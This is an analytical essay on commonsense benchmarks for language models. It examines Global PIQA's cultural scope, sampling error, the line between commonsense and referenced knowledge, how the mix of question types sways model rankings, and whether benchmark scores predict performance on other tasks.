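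Chang and Arnett seem to have come to a similar view. The 2026 version of their paper restates the five rules without the argument about embodiment. In the title, "physical commonsense reasoning" has become "commonsense reasoning", though the benchmark is still called Global PIQA, where the P stands for "physical". The definition now includes "basic world knowledge". They explain that they widened the scope because many of the submitted questions did not cover physical commonsense in a strict sense.

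### Scores and sampling error

In the first version of Global PIQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 91.7% across all languages, 95.6% across those of Western Europe, and 80.2% across those of Sub-Saharan Africa.

A score on 100 questions is only a rough estimate of how a model would do on many more questions of the same kind. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of right answers and $n$ is the number of questions. For a score of 90% on 100 questions, this is 3 points, so the model's true level could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. A difference of five points between two languages may be chance.

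The regional averages are more reliable because they cover more questions. The 16 Sub-Saharan African varieties have 1,600 questions in total and the 14 Western European ones have 1,400, so the standard errors are about 1 point and half a point, respectively. The 15-point gap is far too large to be due to sampling error.

Chance plays a larger part in the scores at the bottom of the list. In October 2025, Microsoft's Phi 4 had the best score in Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan. It scored 66%, though it is a much smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a hundred models answered at random, we would expect the luckiest to score about 62% or 63%, so the result is weak evidence that Phi 4 has any ability in Burushaski.

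It is also hard to say how well people do. Chang and Arnett did not run a full human study, but several groups had a native speaker answer the questions without seeing the key, or reported how often two speakers agreed. The average across 15 people and 12 language varieties was 95.1%, and nobody scored below 91%. The organisers point out that groups who ran such checks may also have written better questions. None of the 12 varieties is from Sub-Saharan Africa, so there is no human score to compare with Gemini's 80.2%. If the questions in some of those languages are harder or have more mistakes in the key, people would score lower too.

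The 2026 version covers 141 language varieties and has scores for newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of them average over 90%. The best model with downloadable weights, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averages 84.9%. For most languages, the best model now scores about as well as the people in the small checks. The best score rose from 87% to 90% in Yoruba and from 95% to 97% in Kannada, and stayed at 93% in Vietnamese. Both increases are within the sampling error.

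The Malayalam score rose from 86% to 94%, but better models may not explain all of the gain. The contributors replaced 22 questions that made no sense, and those questions had probably held down the earlier score. A model can only guess at such questions, so 22 of them would lower its score by about 11 points.

### Separating language, culture and physical reasoning

A model can get a Lingala question wrong because it reads Lingala badly, because it doesn't know how people in Kinshasa cook cassava, or because it doesn't understand what happens to wet starch. Each language in the first version of the benchmark had its own questions, so nobody could tell these causes apart by comparing scores across languages. Chang and Arnett have since released a second set, the parallel split, with the same 103 questions in 131 language varieties.

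Two native English speakers wrote the questions and tried to avoid local dishes and customs. They took ideas from PIQA, PROST, Glenberg and Robertson's scenarios and other tests. Gemini models translated the questions, and native speakers corrected the translations. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing would score 25% on average.

If a model does well on the parallel questions in English but badly on the same questions in another language, it has the physical knowledge but lacks the language. If a model does well on the parallel questions in a language but badly on the questions that speakers of that language wrote, the language is probably not the problem, and the model may lack cultural knowledge.

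The table shows the best score by any model on each set. The figures in brackets are corrected for guessing, like the earlier PIQA scores, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the correction, the locally written questions look easier than they are.

| Language | Parallel questions (%) | Locally written questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100 (1.00) | 96 (0.92) |
| Kannada | 99 (0.99) | 97 (0.94) |
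| Vietnamese | 99 (0.99) | 93 (0.86) |
| Yoruba | 93 (0.91) | 90 (0.80) |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95 (0.93) | 76 (0.52) |
| Lingala | 92 (0.89) | 72 (0.44) |
| Urhobo | 66 (0.55) | 89 (0.78) |
| Idoma | 37 (0.16) | 75 (0.50) |

The clearest finding is that physical reasoning causes very little of the accuracy gap between languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all the parallel questions correctly in English but only 32% of them in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria. Since the questions were the same, the model had the relevant knowledge about objects, but it either didn't understand Ekpeye well enough or couldn't apply that knowledge to questions in Ekpeye.

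The translations support this. Native speakers changed an average of about 25 characters per question in the model's translations, but 209 in Idoma and 274 in Ekpeye, so they must have rewritten most of the text in those two languages. A model that writes a language this badly probably can't read it well either.

Models show the opposite pattern in Lingala and Plateau Malagasy, scoring high on the parallel questions and much lower on the local ones. Chang and Arnett take this as a sign that models know less about these cultures than about the languages. That is the most likely explanation, but there are no human scores for either language, so the local questions could also be faulty or unusually hard. Chang and Arnett note that the local questions vary a lot in difficulty from one language to another.

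In Manipuri, a language of north-eastern India, it is hard to tell why scores differ between two sets of local questions. The best model scores 91% on the set in the Bengali script, of which 17% are culturally specific, and 64% on the set in the Meitei script, all of which are culturally specific. Different people wrote the two sets, so the drop could come from the culture, the script or the questions themselves. Kannada allows a better test of script, since the same local questions exist in two scripts, and the best scores there are 97% and 96%. But the second script is the Latin alphabet, which every model handles well, while few models can have been trained on much text in Meitei, so the Kannada result does not rule out script as a cause of the drop in Manipuri.

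In Urhobo and Idoma, models do better on the local questions, even though these should be harder for an outsider. The wording of some of these questions may reveal the answer, as with the SocialIQA answers that BERT could pick without seeing the question.

The parallel questions aren't entirely free of culture either. The organisers had to drop six of the original 109, mostly because of ambiguities that appeared in translation. One was about melting and dissolving sugar. The difference is as physical as anything in PIQA, but the question relied on English having a separate verb for each, and at least 25 of the language varieties use a single verb for both. Two questions about compass directions had to be removed from the Ekpeye set because Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west. According to the Urhobo contributor, Urhobo has only three colour words of its own, so blue and yellow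 had to be loan words.

### Who decides what is common

The main argument for a broad definition is that only a community can say what its members all know. PIQA's questions about nonstick muffin pans and pierced ears seem neutral to an English speaker only because the customs in them are familiar. A test that includes muffin pans but excludes akki rotti as too cultural would make one community's cooking the standard for everyone.

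The Hawaiian contributors to Global PIQA distinguish Hawaiian ways of thinking from foreign ones, and warn that researchers' choices about data, including their own, can bring in foreign frameworks. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that benchmarks help shape what they measure, and that narrow ones risk entrenching one culture's way of seeing things. Johnson's thesis is about values rather than objects, but the same concern applies to physical commonsense. If developers train their models to do well on tests of American household knowledge, the models will be suited to American households.

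There is also the practical argument that someone in Lagos who uses an AI system in the kitchen needs it to know about palm oil, whether or not that knowledge counts as physical.

The case against the broad definition is that a benchmark's score should measure the ability the benchmark is named for. Someone who reads that a model got 90% on a test of physical commonsense will draw a conclusion about how well it understands objects, which doesn't follow if the test includes questions about mythology and the location of monuments. The share of culturally specific questions also varies by language, so the same score can reflect different abilities. These questions make up 8% of the local questions in Croatian and 100% in Egyptian Arabic. Their share can also affect how models rank.

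The two sides are partly answering different questions. Communities are the right judges of what is common knowledge among their members, and an organiser reading translations can't overrule a Yoruba speaker on what Yoruba speakers know. But a fact can be common knowledge without being physical. Nearly everyone in Vietnam knows when the lunar new year is, which isn't about how objects behave. A benchmark could let contributors judge what is common knowledge in their communities and still apply one standard for what counts as physical.

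The strict standard need not favour English speakers. The palm oil question meets it, while PIQA's question about keeping the clocks in a house accurate arguably doesn't. The group that started from cultural items and worked out their physical properties showed that the standard would also leave plenty of room for local objects.

For these reasons, removing "physical" from the title in 2026 was a good decision, since the benchmark can keep its broad scope without a misleading title. But its local questions are marked only as culturally specific or not, and still lack labels for the kind of knowledge needed to answer them. The parallel questions have such labels. Of the original 109, 67 were about the properties and interactions of objects, 25 about space, 23 about affordances, 13 about time and 13 about counting, with some in more than one category. A Yoruba speaker could label that language's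 100 local questions in an afternoon, noting whether each wrong answer would fail anywhere or only in a Yoruba setting.

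## The line with common and encyclopedic knowledge, and its effect on scores

Global PIQA's questions about the locations of cities and monuments test facts that most people learn from maps, teachers or the news, rather than customs or the behaviour of objects. Plain facts can also enter a physical benchmark less obviously, because people learn a good deal about everyday objects at school.

### Davis's categories

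In a 2023 survey of more than a hundred text benchmarks, Davis separated commonsense from common knowledge, encyclopedic knowledge and expert knowledge. *Dialectical language model evaluation* (Cohn and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) lists this distinction among ten criteria that the survey gives for common sense. Some of the other criteria support the same distinction. Common sense concerns generalities rather than individuals, so it covers what rivers are like but not the length of the Nile. Schools don't teach it explicitly, and people can reason with it to work out things nobody has told them.

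The table applies the four categories to copper. The examples are made up.

| Category | Example | Where people usually learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | A copper pan on a lit stove is too hot to touch | At a stove |
| Common knowledge | Copper conducts electricity | At school |
| Encyclopedic knowledge | Copper melts at 1,085 °C | From a reference work |
| Expert knowledge | How to re-tin the inside of a copper pan | In a workshop |

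All four facts are about the material of an ordinary object, so a benchmark that chooses questions by topic would include them all. PIQA's check for disagreement removed some expert knowledge, but a fact that everyone learned at school would pass it.

Davis found that many benchmarks "do not at all respect" the boundaries between common sense and common, encyclopedic or expert knowledge. Most contained substantial common knowledge, many contained obscure encyclopedic facts, and a few contained expert knowledge. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a high score on such a benchmark is questionable evidence of common sense.

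The survey also contains an argument for ignoring the boundaries, which *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) quotes. According to this argument, the boundaries are "extremely vague", and making them precise would be wasted effort. But the passage adds that if researchers ignored the boundaries, they would just be studying how systems use world knowledge in general.

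The boundaries are vague. Someone who grew up near the sea knows from experience that the tide comes in twice a day, while someone from the mountains knows it from a book. But there are still clear cases on both sides. Whether the line is worth drawing depends on how many questions in a benchmark fall clearly on the wrong side, and Do and colleagues tried to count them.

### Counting the facts in two benchmarks

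Do and colleagues combine common, encyclopedic and expert knowledge into one category, referenced knowledge, which covers facts that people learn from books, schools or official sources rather than from daily experience. They reason that expert facts can become common knowledge over time, and that a fact commonly known to some people can be expert knowledge to others.

They also checked how earlier papers defined commonsense. Apart from a few older or theoretical works, none of the papers they surveyed named a single defining feature. Most gave a short description and cited a 2004 paper on ConceptNet, which describes commonsense as the basic facts that most people possess. By that description, the fact that copper conducts electricity is commonsense.

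To draw a sharper line, Do and colleagues listed eight features that push a piece of knowledge towards one side or the other.

| | Towards commonsense | Towards referenced knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| How people learn it | Through their own experience | Through schools, research or official media |
| What it is about | Daily activities and the use of man-made objects | Science, nature or history; a specific named thing or number |
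| Why people accept it | They share a belief or an observation | Someone has proved it; a law, convention or definition settles it |

They applied this to CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions, and CommonsenseQA 2.0, which has yes/no questions. After three hours of training, three postgraduate students with at least a year of research experience in the area labelled 100 random questions from each benchmark as needing commonsense or referenced knowledge. A week later, when they had presumably forgotten most of their labels, they marked which of the eight features each question had. A majority vote decided each label and feature.

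The students judged that 27% of CommonsenseQA questions (±9 percentage points) and 56% of CommonsenseQA 2.0 questions (±10 points) needed referenced knowledge. One of the 2.0 questions is whether electrons are smaller than mesons, which are short-lived particles that few people have heard of. The listed answer is "no", although an electron is far lighter than any meson and physicists have never found it to have any size. Questions about obscure facts also seem more prone to wrong answer keys, because the people who write and check them are less likely to know the answers.

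Do and colleagues then labelled all 1,221 questions in CommonsenseQA's development set and found that 21.5%, give or take 2.3 points, needed knowledge other than commonsense. About 5% of the questions needed encyclopedic or expert knowledge, and the remaining 16% or so needed common knowledge, the category that is hardest to tell apart from commonsense. CommonsenseQA could therefore be called 95% genuine if some common knowledge is acceptable in a commonsense test, or 78% genuine by Davis's stricter standard.

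The annotators agreed less on CommonsenseQA 2.0 than on CommonsenseQA when choosing between commonsense and referenced knowledge, so the CommonsenseQA 2.0 figure, the more striking of the two, is also less certain. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two people beyond chance (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.47 on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 0.70 on CommonsenseQA.

The two features that best predicted the labels on both benchmarks were whether people can learn the fact from their own experience and whether it is only a shared belief. A decision tree, which sorts questions by a short series of yes/no checks on the features, reproduced 95% of the labels for CommonsenseQA and 85% for CommonsenseQA 2.0. Do and colleagues held out a fifth of the 100 questions for this test, so the tree matched 19 and 17 labels out of 20. The same three people supplied both the labels and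 the features, so the result mainly shows that they were consistent.

The features fit social knowledge better than physical knowledge. Do and colleagues give the example that people are sad at funerals, a shared belief that nobody has written into law or proved. But a hair net lets air through whether or not anyone believes it, and anyone could prove it with a fan. The fact about the net in PIQA's vacuum cleaner question would therefore count as commonsense, because people learn it from experience and it concerns the use of an object, and also as referenced knowledge, because someone could prove it. For physical questions, the way people learn a fact is probably the only one of these features that separates commonsense from referenced knowledge well.

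Do and colleagues did not annotate PIQA, but they briefly examined HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a system chooses the most sensible of four endings for a short text. Some of these texts come from the how-to website WikiHow. Of the 50 WikiHow questions they looked at, about half needed expert or specialised knowledge rather than commonsense. The share in PIQA is probably lower, because its writers took only their ideas from a how-to website, but no one seems to have counted.

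### Do models find facts easier?

Do and colleagues extended the labels to 300 questions from each benchmark and compared the accuracy of four models from 2023 on the two types of question.

| Benchmark | Model | Commonsense (%) | Referenced (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Gemini Pro | 75.5 | 80.6 | 5.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | ChatGPT | 75.1 | 76.1 | 1.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 2 (7B) | 61.4 | 68.7 | 7.3 |
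| CommonsenseQA | Mixtral 8x7B | 72.1 | 79.1 | 7.0 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Gemini Pro | 70.9 | 74.7 | 3.8 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ChatGPT | 66.4 | 64.2 | −2.2 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Llama 2 (7B) | 43.6 | 47.4 | 3.7 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Mixtral 8x7B | 60.9 | 67.9 | 7.0 |

Three of the models did 4 to 7 points worse on commonsense questions, and Do and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning with commonsense is harder for language models than recalling facts. ChatGPT was the exception, and they suggest this is because OpenAI trains it on users' conversations and many users had been trying out commonsense benchmarks on it. They did not test this explanation.

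The sample is too small to support either conclusion. The percentages are consistent with a split of 233 commonsense and 67 referenced questions for CommonsenseQA. If so, Gemini Pro answered 54 of the 67 referenced questions correctly, and three fewer right answers would have closed almost the whole gap between the two groups. Each difference in the table has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and none is much larger than that. Do and colleagues considered a significance test but left it out because the usual one doesn't suit right-or-wrong data. Other tests do exist for such data.

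Seven of the eight differences go in the same direction, which is mild evidence for their view. But all four models answered the same questions, so badly worded commonsense questions would have lowered all four scores. Llama 2 also scored below 50% on yes/no questions, which a lack of knowledge alone can't explain.

### What people agree on

Do and colleagues relied on three trained judges to decide what counts as commonsense. In 2024, the social scientists Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts instead had 2,046 people rate 50 claims each, from the 4,407 they had collected. For each claim, people said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most others would. Whiting and Watts's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, CSSLab, describes the work in *commonsensicality a novel approach to thinking about common sense and measuring it*.

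A later paper uses the same ratings to compare people with language models. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, give each statement a score that works out as

$$m = \sqrt{2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \times a}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who agree with the statement and $a$ is the share who correctly predict what the majority thinks. The first factor is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all give the same answer. For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 21 of them expected others to agree. The first factor is then 0.73, the second is 0.95, and the score is 0.83.

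Statements of fact scored 9.4 points higher on average than opinions, and statements about the physical world scored higher than those about social life. Whiting and Watts had found the same pattern, and that race and political leaning made little difference. These results favor physical benchmarks, because using an answer key means assuming that nearly everyone would choose the same answer, and that assumption is safer for questions about the physical world than for questions about social life.

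Agreement is less helpful for drawing Davis's boundary, because a fact learned at school can be as widely known as one learned from everyday experience. For example, one statement classed as a fact is that the Pope leads the Catholic Church. By Davis's criteria this is common knowledge, since it concerns an individual office and people learn it from others.

Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who all agreed on the same set of claims. Most groups contained either few people or few claims, and they concluded that common sense isn't very common. Each person had rated only about 1% of the claims, though, so a model predicted the rest of their answers, and the conclusion depends heavily on those predictions.

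Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that AI benchmarks are wrong to assume one true answer, because people disagree about what is obvious. They mention audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of a benchmark's labels. When they split their own human raters at random into two halves, the halves' scores for the same statements correlated at only 0.60. Chance must explain part of this low correlation, since each statement had only about 23 ratings, or a dozen per half. The statements also include sayings such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which 12 of 21 people agreed with. Such disagreement doesn't show much about whether people disagree about objects.

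On a related score for individuals, 25 of the 35 language models tested came out below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5% of people. Smaller models with downloadable weights did about as well as larger commercial ones. The models span several generations, and many date from 2024 or earlier. Models score higher when they agree with the majority, including on proverbs, so a model could know everything in PIQA and still lose points.

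### How the mix sets the score

A benchmark with several types of question has a total score that depends on how many there are of each:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, a_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of questions of type $i$, which the benchmark's creators determine, and $a_i$ is the model's accuracy on that type.

Suppose model A gets 96% of strictly physical questions and 84% of cultural ones right, and model B gets 92% and 90%. These accuracies are invented. In Global PIQA, cultural questions made up 39.0% of the total before the organisers chose 100 questions per language, and 59.9% afterwards.

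| Share of cultural questions (%) | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | A |
| 39.0 | 91.3 | 91.2 | A |
| 59.9 | 88.8 | 90.8 | B |
| 100 | 84.0 | 90.0 | B |

Each row compares the same models, but the leader changes with the share of cultural questions. A scores 12 points lower on a wholly cultural test than on a wholly physical one, while B scores only 2 points lower, so B overtakes A when 40% of the questions are cultural. The cultural share of Global PIQA's full pool passed 40% in the 2026 version.

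Adding more questions would not help. With over 10,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 90% is about 0.3 points, so B's two-point lead would be reliable as a result on the official selection. But a reader who took it to mean that B understands objects better would be wrong by four points in the other direction.

Changing the mix of question types can reverse the order of two models only if each is better at one type, because a model that led on both would lead on any mix. The effect therefore matters most when models have similar totals but different strengths, as the best models now often do.

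Do and colleagues' results include a real pair of this kind. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, ChatGPT did better than Mixtral on commonsense questions, and Mixtral did better on referenced ones. About 190 of the 300 questions were referenced, and overall Mixtral answered 196 correctly to ChatGPT's 195. With equal numbers of each type, ChatGPT would have led by 65.3% to 64.4%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

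### Global MMLU and GoldenSwag

Larger studies have examined how changing the mix of questions affects rankings. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, which developers often translate to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 of the questions, 50 from each subject, and marked those that needed knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three annotators reviewed each question. They marked 28% of the questions as culturally sensitive.

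Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the whole sample, on the sensitive questions and on the rest. The ranking on the sensitive questions had an average of 5.7 changes from the whole-sample ranking across languages, compared with 3.4 for the ranking on the rest, and the changes on the sensitive questions were also larger.

That is evidence that the mix matters, but the comparison overstates culture's share of the effect. The other questions make up 72% of the whole sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the ranking on the whole. The sensitive questions are fewer, which makes their ranking noisier. They also cover different subjects, with more than half coming from the humanities and only about 3% from science and mathematics, which supply 45% of the other questions. A model may therefore rank higher on the sensitive questions because it is good at a subject such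 as history.

"Cultural" also means something very different here from what it means in Global PIQA. Of the sensitive questions with a culture label, 86.5% concern Western culture, and about three quarters of those concern the United States. A high score on MMLU's cultural questions therefore largely reflects knowledge of the United States, while a high score on Global PIQA reflects knowledge of things like akki rotti and water puppets.

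Cleaning a benchmark can accidentally change its mix of questions, as HellaSwag shows. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions. About a third of these come from descriptions of videos and the rest from WikiHow. Nearly 40% of the questions had ungrammatical prompts, and in 21% at least one other ending was as good as the official one. In one question about a man sitting on a roof, the official ending has him start pulling up roofing, but an ending marked wrong has him ripping tiles off.

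Chizhov and colleagues also ran ten models on the endings alone, without the opening text. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. They conclude that HellaSwag doesn't accurately measure commonsense reasoning. That may be too harsh, since some wrong endings are absurd whatever comes before them, and it takes some commonsense to notice that. But a model that can choose an ending without the opening text doesn't need to reason about the situation the text describes.

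They then removed every question with one of these faults, along with those that most of the models could answer without the opening. This left 1,525 questions, which they call GoldenSwag. The share of questions from WikiHow rose from 67.7% to 98.2%, because the video descriptions had most of the bad grammar. If Do and colleagues are right that about half of the WikiHow questions need specialised knowledge, and the video questions need none, then the share that need it rose from about a third to about a half. Chizhov and colleagues recommend avoiding overly specific professional knowledge in tests for small models, but none of their filters removed it. The cleaner benchmark may therefore be a worse test of commonsense in Davis's sense. However, this inference rests on a sample of 50 questions, and the filters may have removed specialised questions more often than others.

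### Does the score predict anything else?

A benchmark that mixes different kinds of knowledge might still be useful if its scores predicted how models do on other tasks, which psychologists call criterion validity. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, from August 2026, tests this for four commonsense benchmarks, PIQA, SocialIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and for a revised version of each. The revisions include GoldenSwag and a paraphrase of PIQA.

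The study covers 23 models with downloadable weights, from six families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. It also tested the models on eight other benchmarks, including TRIP, which uses physically implausible stories. The rest cover false beliefs, sarcasm, emotion, timing in dialogues, and various kinds of implied meaning. Three tests unrelated to common sense, such as one on college mathematics and logic, served as controls.

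Except for WinoGrande's revision, the revised benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals did, and they predicted the other tests no better. HellaSwag's average correlation with the eight tests was 0.340 and GoldenSwag's was 0.335, even though nearly all of GoldenSwag comes from one of HellaSwag's two sources. Unlike models A and B in the invented example, models that differ in size by a factor of 70 mostly stay in the same order whatever the mix, because the larger ones are better at nearly everything.

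PIQA had the highest average correlation of the eight versions, but it was still modest at 0.379. Models moved by an average of 5.65 places between the PIQA ranking and the ranking on another test, only about a quarter less than the roughly 7.7 places expected between two random orders of 23 models. The top three models on PIQA and the top three on another test typically had about one model in common.

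PIQA's average is a slightly unfair measure because it includes tasks such as sarcasm detection, which hardly anyone would expect questions about physical commonsense to predict. TRIP is a fairer comparison, and the commonsense benchmarks did much better there. A statistical model learned from five model families and predicted the scores of the sixth. Using only a model's size and its control scores, it explained about 4% of the variation in TRIP accuracy. Adding scores on the four original or revised benchmarks raised this to 45% at best. Commonsense benchmarks also helped to predict scores on the false-belief test and, a little, on one or two others.

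It is less clear that the benchmarks predicted TRIP because they measure something physical. After the researchers allowed for model size, family and control scores, none of the individual correlations remained statistically significant, though with only 23 models even a real connection might not reach significance. They also checked whether social benchmarks best predicted social tests and physical benchmarks best predicted physical tests. Over all pairs, matching benchmarks and tests correlated less than mismatched ones. The physical tests came closest to the expected pattern, but not consistently.

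Some of these weak results probably come from noise in the tests rather than flaws in the benchmarks. The emotion test had 31 questions after cleaning, and the one on timing in dialogues had 60. With 31 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 9 points, and no benchmark can predict that random variation. The models also date from 2022 to 2024, and it is not known whether the pattern holds for current ones. Still, the study provides little evidence that a PIQA score measures a separate physical ability rather than general ability plus something that also helps with TRIP.

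### Labels, separate scores and filters

Benchmark makers can deal with mixed questions by filtering out the ones that don't belong, reporting a separate score for each type, or labeling every question by type and letting users decide how to use the labels.

Filtering gives a single score, which most readers want, but it requires a yes-or-no decision on every disputed case, and even trained annotators disagreed about many of them. On CommonsenseQA, a strict filter would remove more than a fifth of the questions and a lenient one about a twentieth. Filtering can also unintentionally change the mix of questions, as it may have done with GoldenSwag. For Global PIQA, removing every culturally specific question would leave the Yoruba and Hindi sets empty, though many of those questions are physical.

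Singh and colleagues recommend separate scores for sensitive and other questions. For models A and B, these would show that A is better on physical questions and B on cultural ones. But each score would be less precise, because it would use fewer questions. Of 100 questions in one language, perhaps 40 would be strictly physical, and a score of 90% on 40 questions has a standard error of almost 5 points. Separate scores for each language would therefore be close to useless, but a physical score pooled over all languages would use thousands of questions. PIQA's 1,838 validation questions are also enough for separate scores. If a fifth of them needed referenced knowledge, the standard error at 90% would be about 1.6 points for that fifth and 0.8 for the rest.

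Labels seem the best choice because anyone can use them to compute separate scores or filter the questions. They also deal better with the vague boundary. If the benchmark's makers publish each annotator's vote, a reader who wants a strict test can keep only the questions that every annotator called physical commonsense, while others can include questions that need some school knowledge. Global PIQA has taken a first step by labeling culturally specific questions.

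Labels can't show whether a system worked out its answer or remembered it. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo propose questioning models in a dialogue instead, using follow-up questions to check whether the answers are consistent. In their tests, a 2023 version of ChatGPT answered that a large circle could fit entirely inside a smaller one, even though its explanation included the condition that rules this out. A multiple-choice score would have recorded one wrong answer but not the contradiction. But a dialogue takes an expert's time for each model and yields no score, so it can't replace a benchmark that developers run on every new version.

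Labelling PIQA's validation set would not take long, since it is about one and a half times as large as the set of CommonsenseQA questions that Do and colleagues labelled. With the labels, someone could repeat *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* and see whether PIQA's strictly physical questions predict performance on TRIP any better than the rest do.
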